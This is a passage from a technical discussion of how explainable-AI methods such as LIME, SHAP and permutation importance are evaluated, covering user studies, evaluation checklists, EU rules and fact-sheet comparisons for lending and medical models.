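The classifier was bad, so students were right to trust it less. But an explanation that made people distrust every model would have produced the same fall in trust. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to include a good classifier and check that students still trusted it.

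All six experiments used text or photographs rather than tables of numbers, which are what lenders have. LIME needs extra binning and sampling steps for tables, and these later caused trouble. None of the experiments compared repeated explanations of the same input. The participants were looking for faults in a model, so the studies did not test whether someone affected by a decision could understand it, or whether a professional would make better decisions.

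*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites LIME's experiment with people as a good example of human-grounded evaluation. This description is fair, and it limits the claims that belong under V1 in LIME's fact sheet. The sheet describes each of the six experiments in a line or two and refers readers to the 2016 paper for details. It leaves out the participants and results, so a lender could not tell from the sheet that nobody had tested the version of LIME the lender would use.

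### Tests with a known answer

LIME's first simulation is a test with a known answer. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, describe three ways to get such an answer. A tester can read it from a transparent model, generate data by a known rule, or ask people to mark what matters, such as the part of a photograph that contains the animal.

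Synthetic experiments can expose faults that other measures miss. Stefanowski reports experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which rule-based methods missed some relevant features as the number of features grew. Methods that score features also missed some and gave others the wrong weight. Guidotti concluded that a close match between a surrogate's outputs and the model's can be misleading.

Generated data also have a weakness, because the tester knows the rule behind the data but not what the model has learnt from them. Suppose the risk of default in a set of generated loans depends only on the loan amount. A model trained on these data may rely on the monthly instalment instead, like model B in the retraining example, and predict just as well. The test would then penalise a sound explanation, which names the instalment, and reward one that names the loan amount, which the model does not use.

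High accuracy does not rule this out, but the tester can check by varying the loan amount while keeping the instalment fixed. If the model's output stays the same, the "known" answer is wrong for this model. The third LIME simulation had a partial safeguard of this kind. The two forests in each pair differed in accuracy once the artificial words stopped being informative, which suggests they had relied on those words to different degrees.

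The tester can read which features a transparent model uses. But such models are usually simple, and a good result may not carry over to a model with several hundred trees. A linear model also suits LIME particularly well, because LIME's surrogate is linear. Even when a model is fully readable, it is sometimes unclear how much credit each feature deserves, as the disagreements over Loan 1 showed.

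Human markings are the least reliable reference for soundness. Someone asked to mark what identifies a wolf would outline the animal, so LIME's correct explanation of the classifier that relied on snow would score close to zero. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects warnings from many researchers against confusing plausibility (how reasonable an explanation looks) with correctness. People can't tell just by looking at an odd explanation whether the method has failed or has correctly described a flawed model.

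The same confusion affects user studies that ask for preferences. Stefanowski describes an online survey with 148 responses in which people chose the best explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. ProtoPNet, a method based on typical examples, scored highest with 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for two others. People's choices correlated with the body parts they had said they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. The survey measured which explanations matched people's expectations, so an explanation could score well even if the network had relied on other features.

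### How often researchers test with people

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in five included an evaluation with users. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few convincing-looking examples that the researchers may have picked for that reason.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Suh and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read these and discarded 16 that were off topic. Of the rest, 128 had tested explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

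This is probably an undercount. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "trial", "feedback" and "interview", but the list omits "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" would count as having no human evaluation. The total also includes papers that apply an existing method or use explanations for scientific discovery, many of which have less need for user tests. Suh and colleagues point out that the rate would still be only 7% if their search had missed nine out of ten studies. For papers that introduce a method, one in five is the better estimate, though it covers only leading conferences up to 2020.

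The quality of the studies is as much a problem as their number. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or compared the output with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Any of these studies would allow an author to write "yes" under V1 on a fact sheet.

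Some researchers are also wary of even well-run user studies. Nauta and colleagues cite the objection that participants favour simple explanations close to their expectations, which penalises methods that describe the model more accurately. This is a good reason not to use user studies (V1) as evidence of soundness (U1), but they are still needed because no computation can establish whether people understand an explanation.

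### Acceptance, trust and correct decisions

User studies often measure whether people accept a model's advice or trust it. Neither is the same as deciding well. Take an invented trial in which loan officers judge 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
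| Followed the model when it was wrong | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total acceptance | 80% | 96% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

The explanations raised the officers' acceptance of the advice by 16 percentage points but gave the lender no more correct decisions overall. The officers gained eight by following good advice more often and lost eight by following bad advice more often.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a controlled study of whether clinicians accept a system's advice. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions about short case descriptions before and after seeing the advice. Some saw only the result, some saw the result with SHAP scores, and some also received an explanation in clinical terms. Those who received the clinical explanation accepted the advice more than the other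 two groups did. Clinicians who accepted the advice more also tended to report greater trust, satisfaction and usability.

For a hospital choosing how to present advice, this is useful evidence that SHAP scores need translating into the clinicians' own terms. But the study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, so it does not show that patients would receive the right amount of blood more often, and higher acceptance would be harmful if the system's advice were poor.

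The wording or layout of an explanation may affect users' ratings more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which scores each feature by removing it alone, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But when the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 did better only when it appeared as text and SHAP as a chart, so its apparent advantage was largely a preference for text.

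People can also like SHAP without knowing what it shows. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the explanations matched their clinical experience, but one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most found the charts intuitive after a brief explanation, which suggests that a lender should also budget for some training.

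Smaller panels gave similarly favourable opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6. Both papers warn against treating these opinions as evidence of clinical benefit. A summary of the opinions under V1 can easily omit that warning.

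Evidence about decisions is scarcer and less encouraging. Orlowska studied clinicians deciding whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. They saw a model's predictions with either SHAP scores or a small decision tree, and rated SHAP as easier to understand and more helpful. They followed the model's advice 86% of the time, although it was right in only 50% of the cases. If both percentages refer to the same set of responses, the clinicians followed at least 72% of the wrong advice, because following all the right advice accounts for only 50 of the 86 points. Showing that the explanations caused this would require knowing how often clinicians follow the same predictions without them.

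DHInsights (2026), a health technology publication, reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared various kinds of help for primary care physicians and lay people judging images of skin lesions, including an AI prediction alone and text explanations written by a language model. In some situations, adding an explanation may have done more harm than good, possibly because people found its mere presence persuasive. This is consistent with the over-reliance that He and colleagues found in their loan experiment.

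Other results are more favorable. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the risk of complications after surgery and shows the three features that contributed most. Physicians' own risk assessments improved by a net 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. But the physicians saw the estimates and the features together, so the estimates alone might have produced the improvement. A trial of an explanation method needs a comparison group that receives the predictions without explanations.

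### Testing the parts and the whole

Sokol and Vogt argue that researchers wrongly treat an explanation system as a single object and should test its parts separately. The algorithm calculates information about the model, such as SHAP scores. The presentation turns this into a chart or a sentence. The delivery is how the person receives it, which may include asking questions. Suppose that loan officers make worse decisions after a lender introduces SHAP. The scores may be inaccurate because the software sampled too few subsets, the officers may misread the colours on the chart, or they may have no chance to ask what a score means. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a user study that measured only the officers' decisions would not show which one the lender has.

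Sokol and Vogt compare their approach to software testing, in which programmers check each component, then groups of components, then the complete program, and finally whether it meets the users' needs. Most tests of the algorithm can be computational, but tests of presentation and delivery need people.

The separation matters most when an explanation is persuasive but wrong. Such an explanation could score highly in a study of participants' opinions because they may find it clear and convincing. Sokol and Vogt consider this case dangerous, but regard a correct but ineffective explanation as merely wasted effort. They also want testers to account for the model's quality, because people may mistake a sound explanation of a bad prediction for a bad explanation.

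Their approach would reduce the number of user studies. For example, a new algorithm for producing counterfactuals would need only computational tests, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals with people. An ante-hoc explanation would need only tests with people, because it is truthful by construction. Suh and colleagues are stricter, comparing an untested explanation method to a drug that has not been through clinical trials. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule settles much of this disagreement. A programmer who claims to have made SHAP faster needs to show that the scores are still accurate, but one who claims that applicants will understand the scores needs to test this with applicants.

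This saves less work than it seems to, though, because, as Sokol and Vogt also stress, results from one setting often fail to carry over to another. A lender would still need to test counterfactuals on applicants even if a study had shown that students understand counterfactuals about animals. Truthful explanations can also mislead. Sokol and Vogt cite research in which people wrongly assumed that the feature at the top of a decision tree was the most important one.

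The whole system still needs to be tested in use, because parts that work separately can fail together. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system that offered SHAP explanations of work schedules. Only 82 of 156 nurses looked at them regularly. A laboratory study would not have revealed this, because its participants look at what they are given. Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The researchers did not test whether the nurses interpreted the scores correctly.

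A lender could run a more informative trial by randomly assigning loan officers to see predictions alone, predictions with SHAP scores, or predictions with the same scores put into words. The officers would judge past loans with known outcomes, and the lender should report their decisions separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. The trial would leave out applicants the lender had refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

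Applicants need a different test because they do not predict defaults. After reading the explanation, each applicant could say what change she thinks would have led to approval, and the lender could check her answer by running the model on the altered application.

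## Later checklists and how far they are used

Since 2020, other groups have published checklists, property lists and templates for explanations. The non-profit Partnership on AI proposed the XAI Toolsheet for explainable AI (XAI) software in *Making It Easier to Compare the Tools for Explainable AI*. Nauta and colleagues listed twelve properties of a good explanation, called Co-12. Dembinsky and colleagues' VXAI framework sorts published metrics under seven properties. Two checklists come from medicine: an explainability card by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, and CLIX-M, which covers systems that help clinicians make decisions. The XAI Evaluation Card, by Gipiškis and Kurasova, documents a metric, such as the deletion score, rather than an explanation method.

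| Checklist | What it covers | Who completes or uses it | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability Fact Sheet | A method: 36 requirements | Ideally the method's designers | Suggests some |
| XAI Toolsheet | A software tool: 22 dimensions | Tool developers | None |
| Co-12 | Explanation quality: 12 properties | Researchers choosing tests | 29 tests without participants |
| VXAI | Explanation quality: 7 properties | Researchers and engineers choosing metrics | 41 groups |
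| FDA researchers' card | A method used with a particular medical model: a description and 4 criteria | Mainly device developers and evaluators | Several options per criterion |
| CLIX-M | The explanations in a clinical system: 14 items | Clinicians and data scientists | Suggests some |
| XAI Evaluation Card | A metric: 12 fields | The metric's inventors | The metric is the subject |

None of them sets a pass mark.

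### Documenting the tool or the metric

Partnership on AI found more than 150 explanation tools published between 2015 and 2021. It worried that, with so many available, developers would pick one just to show they had made an effort. The Toolsheet summarises a tool on one page to help developers choose. Eight of its 22 dimensions cover basic facts, such as the tool's developers, licence and cost. Another eight describe what the tool can do, such as which kinds of data and model it supports. The remaining six cover its explanations and their use, such as whether they are in plain English and whether users can adapt them to different readers.

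The licence and cost are useful additions to the fact sheet, because a lender needs working software as well as a method. But no dimension covers whether the explanations are true to the model or stay the same from run to run. Suppose two packages offer Kernel SHAP, and the first evaluates ten times as many subsets of features as the second. Their Toolsheets could match in every technical entry, even though the first package gives much steadier scores.

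The XAI Evaluation Card would help a reader interpret a deletion score on a fact sheet. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation metrics. They found that inventors often do not state which property a metric measures or where its results are valid, and that researchers rarely acknowledge disagreements between metrics. The card has fields for the metric's target property, assumptions, known failures and "gaming risk", which is how a method could score well without giving better explanations. Another field records which metric should take priority when two conflict. In the worked example, the deletion test takes priority over the insertion test when an auditor needs to find the features that are necessary to a model.

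None of the twelve fields records whether a high or a low score is good. In their worked example, the authors read deletion scores the wrong way round, a mistake they might have noticed with such a field.

### Co-12 and VXAI

Six of the Co-12 properties concern an explanation's content:

- Correctness: it is true to the model.
- Completeness: it covers the model's behaviour.
- Consistency: identical inputs get identical explanations.
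- Continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations.
- Contrastivity: it distinguishes one outcome from another.
- Covariate complexity: people can understand the features it uses.

Compactness, composition and confidence concern how an explanation is presented, while context, coherence and controllability concern the person who receives it. Nauta and colleagues advise researchers to choose several tests that together cover as many properties as possible.

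Few researchers had done so. About 180 of the papers they reviewed introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively. Most tested only one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 tested exactly one. That property was often coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or believe, which is not evidence of correctness.

VXAI has a narrower scope. Its seven properties are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues left out controllability, partly because measuring it requires users. They also left out confidence, because they regard a confidence figure as extra information rather than a quality of the explanation. They do not expect separately trained models to get similar explanations, since such models may reason differently. A lender that used VXAI in place of a fact sheet would therefore have no entries for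 interactiveness (U4), information leakage (S1) or the uncertainty that S4 covers.

VXAI is more helpful than the fact sheet for choosing a test, because it sorts the metrics by how far the tester must intervene:

| What the tester needs | Metric groups |
|---|---|
| Only the explanation and the input | 13 |
| The model's outputs or internal activity | 13 |
| Altered inputs | 7 |
| An altered or retrained model | 6 |
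| Special data or models with a known answer | 2 |

A lender with a finished model will mostly use the first three rows. The other rows are more useful to researchers evaluating a method in general.

There are no pass marks, so Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing each score with that of a simple or random explanation. For example, if a method gets a deletion score of 0.30, where low is good, and a random ranking of the features gets 0.60, the method does much better than chance. It would be barely better than chance if the random ranking got 0.32.

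They also warn against judging a method by a metric it was designed to optimise. A program that searches for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal will score well on a measure of how small its changes are, but that score is weak evidence of whether the applicant could make the change.

### The FDA researchers' card

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues propose a card for explanations in medical devices. All four authors work at the FDA, and they write that they want to start a discussion. This is a research paper, not a regulation, so it does not require manufacturers to complete the card.

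The first part of the card describes the method, its audience, the task and model it is used with, its known failures and how its developers validated it. The second part reports results for four criteria, which evaluators should take in this order:

1. Consistency: the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly, for example because a patient moved.
2. Plausibility: it agrees with what an expert would point to.
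3. Fidelity: it reflects how the model reached its output.
4. Usefulness: it helps clinicians do the task better or faster.

A method should pass the first three before clinicians spend time on the fourth.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on two methods that produce heatmaps for image models. Eigen CAM finds the dominant patterns in a network's internal activity. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures how much each removal affects the prediction. The test images were 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion in a known place. The network had been trained to detect lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breast tissue and did so perfectly, so the researchers tested it on lesions with a radius of 5 mm to produce some mistakes.

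To test consistency, they changed the X-ray dose and rotated the images, then compared the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps' similarity fluctuated noticeably, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. In one example they rotated an image by 50 degrees, which is a severe test of a criterion about slight changes.

To measure plausibility, they drew a box around the most strongly highlighted point and compared it with a box around the lesion. Their measure, intersection over union, divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 mm² that share 50 mm² cover 150 mm² in total, so they score 0.33. Ablation CAM scored significantly higher than Eigen CAM, which tends to show broad patterns and can miss a small lesion.

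One fidelity test randomised layers of the network, and another masked the most highlighted region. Masking the region that Eigen CAM highlighted left accuracy largely intact, so the network probably did not depend on that region. With Ablation CAM, both the heatmaps and the accuracy changed, which suggests that its heatmaps were more faithful.

The randomisation test randomises a network's layers, which lowers its accuracy whichever method produces the heatmaps, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence about either method. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone would have made both methods look faithful.

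One of their illustrations of high fidelity is also doubtful. Masking the most highlighted region changed the heatmap a great deal but left the prediction the same. This result would count against the heatmap in a deletion test, because the network did not need the region marked as most important.

The researchers did not test usefulness, so the study does not show whether either method would help a radiologist. Methods must meet a threshold to go on to the next stage, but the researchers set no thresholds and leave each developer to choose and justify them. If one method has an average overlap of 0.4 with the lesions and another has 0.2, only the first would pass with a threshold of 0.3, both would pass with 0.1, and neither would pass with 0.5. Two manufacturers could therefore test the same method, get the same result and reach opposite decisions.

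### Plausibility before fidelity

The order of the criteria could lead an evaluator to reject a true explanation. In the earlier example, the model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, so a correct heatmap highlights the label. Because that heatmap does not overlap the lesion, it fails on plausibility before anyone has measured its fidelity.

Lago and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a heatmap correctly shows that a flawed classifier relies on patient information in the background. They conclude that evaluators should assess plausibility and fidelity independently. A procedure that stops at the first failure does not do this, because the evaluator never learns which of two quite different problems has occurred:

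| | Faithful to the model | Not faithful to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Test it with clinicians | Reject it: it is convincing but wrong |
| Implausible | Investigate the model | Reject the method |

The researchers give two reasons for testing plausibility before fidelity. An implausible explanation may offer little insight, however closely it follows the model, and early screening saves clinicians' time. But testing fidelity first would take no more of their time, because both tests can use existing images, and with real images only the plausibility test needs experts to mark the lesions. It would also separate the two cases in the bottom row.

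Their order is safer when the evaluator already knows that the model relies on the right part of the image, because an implausible heatmap is then probably the method's fault. This is easier to arrange with synthetic images, since the researchers control what the images contain. With real mammograms, people may want an explanation because they don't know what the model relies on. Someone who looked at the rejected heatmaps might still notice that they all highlighted the label, but a program that recorded only the overlap would miss it.

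Dembinsky and colleagues prefer a different order: fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility. They accept, though, that priorities depend on the use.

Screening for consistency first carries a similar risk. As the income example showed, two applicants on either side of a threshold can have sharply different correct explanations, so a method that reported them correctly would look unreliable.

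### CLIX-M

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) introduced the other medical checklist in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. It covers the purpose of the explanations, three clinical attributes and ten more items on the explanations and the model. For each item, it indicates which section of a research paper should report the result.

Unlike Sokol and Flach, Brankovic and colleagues divide the work by expertise. Data scientists handle the technical items, and clinicians rate the explanations for domain relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales, for example from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". The researchers recommend asking several experts, because clinicians may reason differently about the same case. They advise against adding up the three ratings, except to get a general impression. How high a rating needs to be depends on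 the purpose.

Their example of a relevant but unhelpful factor is how long a patient has been in hospital. A long stay indicates a higher risk of deterioration, but a doctor cannot change how long the patient has already been there. They advise developers to show only highly relevant, actionable factors on clinicians' dashboards, with others as optional context. This could conflict with soundness. If the model's warning depends mainly on the length of stay, a dashboard that leaves it out misleads the doctor about the reason for the warning. The same problem arises when a lender leaves out age.

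The correctness item has a more serious weakness. Brankovic and colleagues define correctness as the share of explanations that match a known right answer, where one exists. For images, one measure they suggest for both correctness and domain relevance is the hit rate, which is how often a heatmap highlights the region known to be relevant. A heatmap that accurately shows the model relying on the hospital's label would therefore fail both items, and a hospital could count a single test as two pieces of evidence. For image models, CLIX-M needs a separate test of whether the explanation is true to the model.

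Brankovic and colleagues give some familiar tests unexpected names. To measure confidence, they suggest training the model several times with different seeds and samples and seeing how much each feature's importance varies, which is a test of retraining consistency. Their consistency item includes checking how sensitive the explanations are to design choices, and whether the explanations agree on which features are most important and on whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

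Under the robustness item, developers who combine several explanation methods should report how they did so. Combining methods, for example by majority vote, can hide a disagreement instead of resolving it. The explanations for Loan 1 compared the applicant with different people, so averaging them would not answer any of the questions they were meant to answer.

Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to refine it through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards agreement over several rounds. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reports that Brankovic and colleagues want clinical validation before anyone adopts CLIX-M as a reporting standard. In their own paper, however, they encourage early adoption and expect trials at several institutions to come last, as use of the checklist spreads. Hospitals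 may therefore be using it well before anyone knows whether it improves explanations or decisions.

### Signs of use

Partnership on AI planned a database of Toolsheets for the 152 tools it had reviewed. It is unclear how many completed sheets have come from this plan or from the repository that Sokol and Flach proposed.

There is more evidence that researchers use Co-12, though often selectively. Arrighi and colleagues, for example, left out consistency. *EXCODER* (2026), which concerns models of data recorded over time, covers five of the twelve properties: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It measures coherence by how far different explanation methods agree. Nauta and colleagues list this as an acceptable test, but it is a poor substitute for the fact sheet's coherence requirement (U7), which concerns the recipient's beliefs, because two methods can agree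 on a reason that an applicant finds hard to believe.

CLIX-M was published in June 2025, and the EQUATOR Network, which maintains a library of reporting guidelines for health research, added an entry for it that month under the title *Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. A university repository lists 16 Scopus citations of the paper by Brankovic and colleagues. Neither the citations nor the library entry is evidence that anyone has completed the checklist or that it has been validated.

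*Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* applied CLIX-M loosely to explanations of blood-sugar predictions for people with diabetes. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers looked for support in the medical literature. They concluded that the explanations satisfied CLIX-M's "requirement for clinical plausibility". But CLIX-M has clinicians rate explanations and sets no passing score, so this conclusion was the researchers' own judgement. They also describe transparency and reproducibility as principles of CLIX-M, although neither is one of its 14 items.

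Many medical studies do not report the basic tests that these checklists call for. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviews 62 studies, of which 16 evaluated fidelity and 10 evaluated consistency under small changes to the input. Nine surveyed clinicians about whether they trusted the explanations or found them useful. Only 18 explicitly reported clinical validation. A hospital trying to complete a checklist from published studies would therefore often find nothing to enter, though these figures do not show whether checklists would help.

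### How fully people report on their own work

Evaluation reports for AI models in general give some idea of how completely people would fill in a voluntary sheet. For *Evaluation Cards*, a project unrelated to the XAI Evaluation Card, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests). They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random a language model's answers are.

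At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9%. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

The benchmarks were also sparsely documented. The median benchmark had entries for 10.7% of the information Reuel and colleagues looked for, or about 3 of 28 fields. The field where developers could report whether a benchmark or model was still maintained was always empty.

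Some of these gaps may come from how the researchers collected the data. Their software drew on existing databases and leaderboards, so it could have missed a setting that a developer had stated elsewhere. It matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a detailed description, which alone would lower the median. The project was also new, so developers had had little time to volunteer information.

Even with these reservations, the results are discouraging for fact sheets, because a temperature is a single number that the tester already knows, whereas a good entry for soundness (U1) requires an experiment. Sokol and Flach prefer that a method's designers write its sheet, but the comparison between developers and outside evaluators is a reason for someone else to write a second one.

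A second sheet on the same method, written by a different author, would also reveal disagreements. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported results for the same model and metric. If test scores vary this much, two authors could easily disagree on a judgement such as whether LIME explanations can be personalised.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the poor uptake of earlier templates partly to having to fill them in by hand, so they extract as much as possible automatically. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model could draft a card's factual fields from the paper, while the paper's authors judge matters such as gaming risk. They propose starting with workshops, having reviewers check the cards, and adding the cards to the checklists that major conferences already use.

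Automation would help with some parts of a fact sheet. Software could often identify from a paper whether a method explains single predictions (F4) or works with any model (F6), but it could not extract a stability result if nobody had tested stability by running the method more than once.

### Law and standards

In his slides, Sokol also suggests using the fact sheet as a checklist for inspection, compliance and certification. A regulator could adopt it, but the main European rules on explaining automated decisions do not require it or any of its successors.

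The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output. Where applicable, the instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. Neither article specifies an explanation method, a metric or a minimum score.

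Under the original 2024 text, the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender therefore needs to check the amended timetable rather than rely on the 2024 text.

EU data protection law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must get an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

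ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from the international standards bodies, describes what different groups want from explanations and which approaches can provide it. It is guidance, so a lender has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

A completed fact sheet could still save a provider some work under Article 13, because its entries on audience (O6), caveats (F9) and soundness (U1) contain information that belongs in a system's instructions. It would not meet the lender's obligation to explain an individual applicant's refusal to her, because it describes only the method that might produce such an explanation.

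## Comparing LIME, SHAP and permutation importance with a fact sheet

Sokol and Flach wanted people to use fact sheets to compare explanation methods. They liken the uniform layout to a nutrition label, on which shoppers know where to look. But they published only LIME's sheet with the template, so anyone comparing LIME with SHAP and permutation importance has to fill in sheets for the other two.

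The letters in this shortened sheet give the basis for each entry: P for the published LIME sheet, T for a theorem, E for an experiment, and I for an inference from how the method works.

| Requirement | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (F3) | One prediction (P) | One prediction (I) | The model's performance (I) |
| Scope (F4) | Local (P) | Local (I) | Global (I) |
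| Cost (F5) | One model run per altered copy (P) | Subsets double with each feature (T); much faster for trees (T) | One model run per row, column and shuffle (I) |
| Model access (F6) | Any model; classifiers must output probabilities (P) | Any model; Tree SHAP needs the trees (I) | Any model whose performance someone can score (I) |
| Known outcomes (F9) | Not needed (I) | Not needed (I) | Needed (I) |
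| Main caveat (F9) | Binning spreads the copies widely (P) | Scores depend on how missing features are filled in (T) | Columns that duplicate each other can all look unimportant (E) |
| Soundness (U1) | Three errors to measure; no values given (P) | Exact only for a chosen baseline and treatment of missing features (T) | No surrogate error (I) |
| Coverage (U2) | One case (P) | One case (I) | An average over the data set (I) |
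| Actionability (U5) | No size of change (P) | No size of change (I) | No advice for an individual (I) |
| Leakage (S1) | Only through bins (P); contradicted by tests (E) | Leaks in some tests (E) | Averages reveal little about one person (I) |
| Rerun stability (S3) | Varies unless the seed is fixed (P, E) | Exact versions repeat (T); sampled ones vary (E) | Varies; more shuffles help (I) |
| Similar inputs (S3) | Often sensitive (E) | Less sensitive than LIME in several tests (E) | Not applicable (I) |

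A published entry is not always the most reliable one, as the leakage row illustrates. An inferred entry can be close to certain. For example, we can tell without an experiment that permutation importance requires known outcomes.

### Differences that settle a choice

Scope often determines which method is suitable. Permutation importance can't explain to an applicant why they were refused, however well it meets the other requirements. A developer who wants to know which columns the model's accuracy depends on can't learn this from a single LIME or SHAP explanation.

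Access to the model can be just as decisive. Suppose a lender buys decisions from a supplier that returns only "approve" or "refuse" and keeps its decision trees secret. The lender can't use Tree SHAP without the trees. Permutation importance requires data on which borrowers repaid, and a new lender offering three-year loans won't have that for years. That leaves Kernel SHAP, or LIME with each decision entered as a probability of 0 or 1.

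For cost, a lender has to put in its own numbers. With 10,000 applicants and twelve features, the approximate number of predictions might be:

| Method | Settings | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 30 shuffles of each column | 3.6 million |
| LIME | 5,000 copies per applicant | 50 million |
| Kernel SHAP | All 4,096 subsets, each filled in from 100 background rows | 4.1 billion |

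*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists heavy computation as a drawback of LIME compared with specialised versions of SHAP, such as Tree SHAP, especially when there are many predictions to explain. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tree SHAP's computation grows with the product of the number of trees, the leaves per tree and the square of the tree depth. For 300 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is about 240,000 basic steps per applicant. The fact sheet's entry on computation should therefore specify which version of SHAP it describes.

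### Entries that answer different questions

Some rows are not comparable, even though they appear to be. Suppose a model has picked up a chance pattern and adds 5 percentage points to the predicted risk of applications with odd reference numbers. Half the reference numbers are odd, and the numbers are unrelated to repayment or to any other feature. SHAP gives the reference number a score of +2.5 points for applications with odd numbers and −2.5 for the rest. Permutation importance gives it a score of about zero on new data, because shuffling a meaningless column does not make the model less accurate on average.

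Both results are correct, because SHAP measures how much each feature changed a prediction, while permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each feature. An auditor looking for irrelevant influences on predictions needs the SHAP result rather than an average of the two, which would measure neither quantity.

Metrics for explanation quality have the same limitation. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein, in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, report that researchers designed many metrics for post-hoc feature scores, which makes other kinds of explanation hard to compare. For example, a tester can measure whether similar applicants get similar SHAP scores, but can't run this test on permutation importance, which doesn't score individual applicants.

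SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey include as a borderline case, is a fairer comparison for permutation importance. It uses the Shapley formula to divide up the model's predictive performance instead of a single prediction. Suppose two columns together improve a performance score by 0.20, and either one alone improves it by 0.18. Permutation importance gives each column 0.02, the loss when the other is still intact. SAGE gives each 0.10, the average of the 0.18 it adds when it comes first and the 0.02 it adds when it comes second. Both methods measure how the columns affect predictive performance, so the difference between their scores is informative. It shows that the columns matter but that the model would perform almost as well with only one of them.

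### How often methods disagree

Under S3, Sokol and Flach also say that explanations from different methods should ideally be comparable when the training data are fixed. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues tested how far this holds.

They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 24 thought the raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

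Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a default risk lists, in order, the loan amount (raises it), income (lowers it) and credit history (raises it), and another lists the loan amount (raises it), credit history (lowers it) and income (lowers it).

| Measure | What has to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both top lists | 1.00 |
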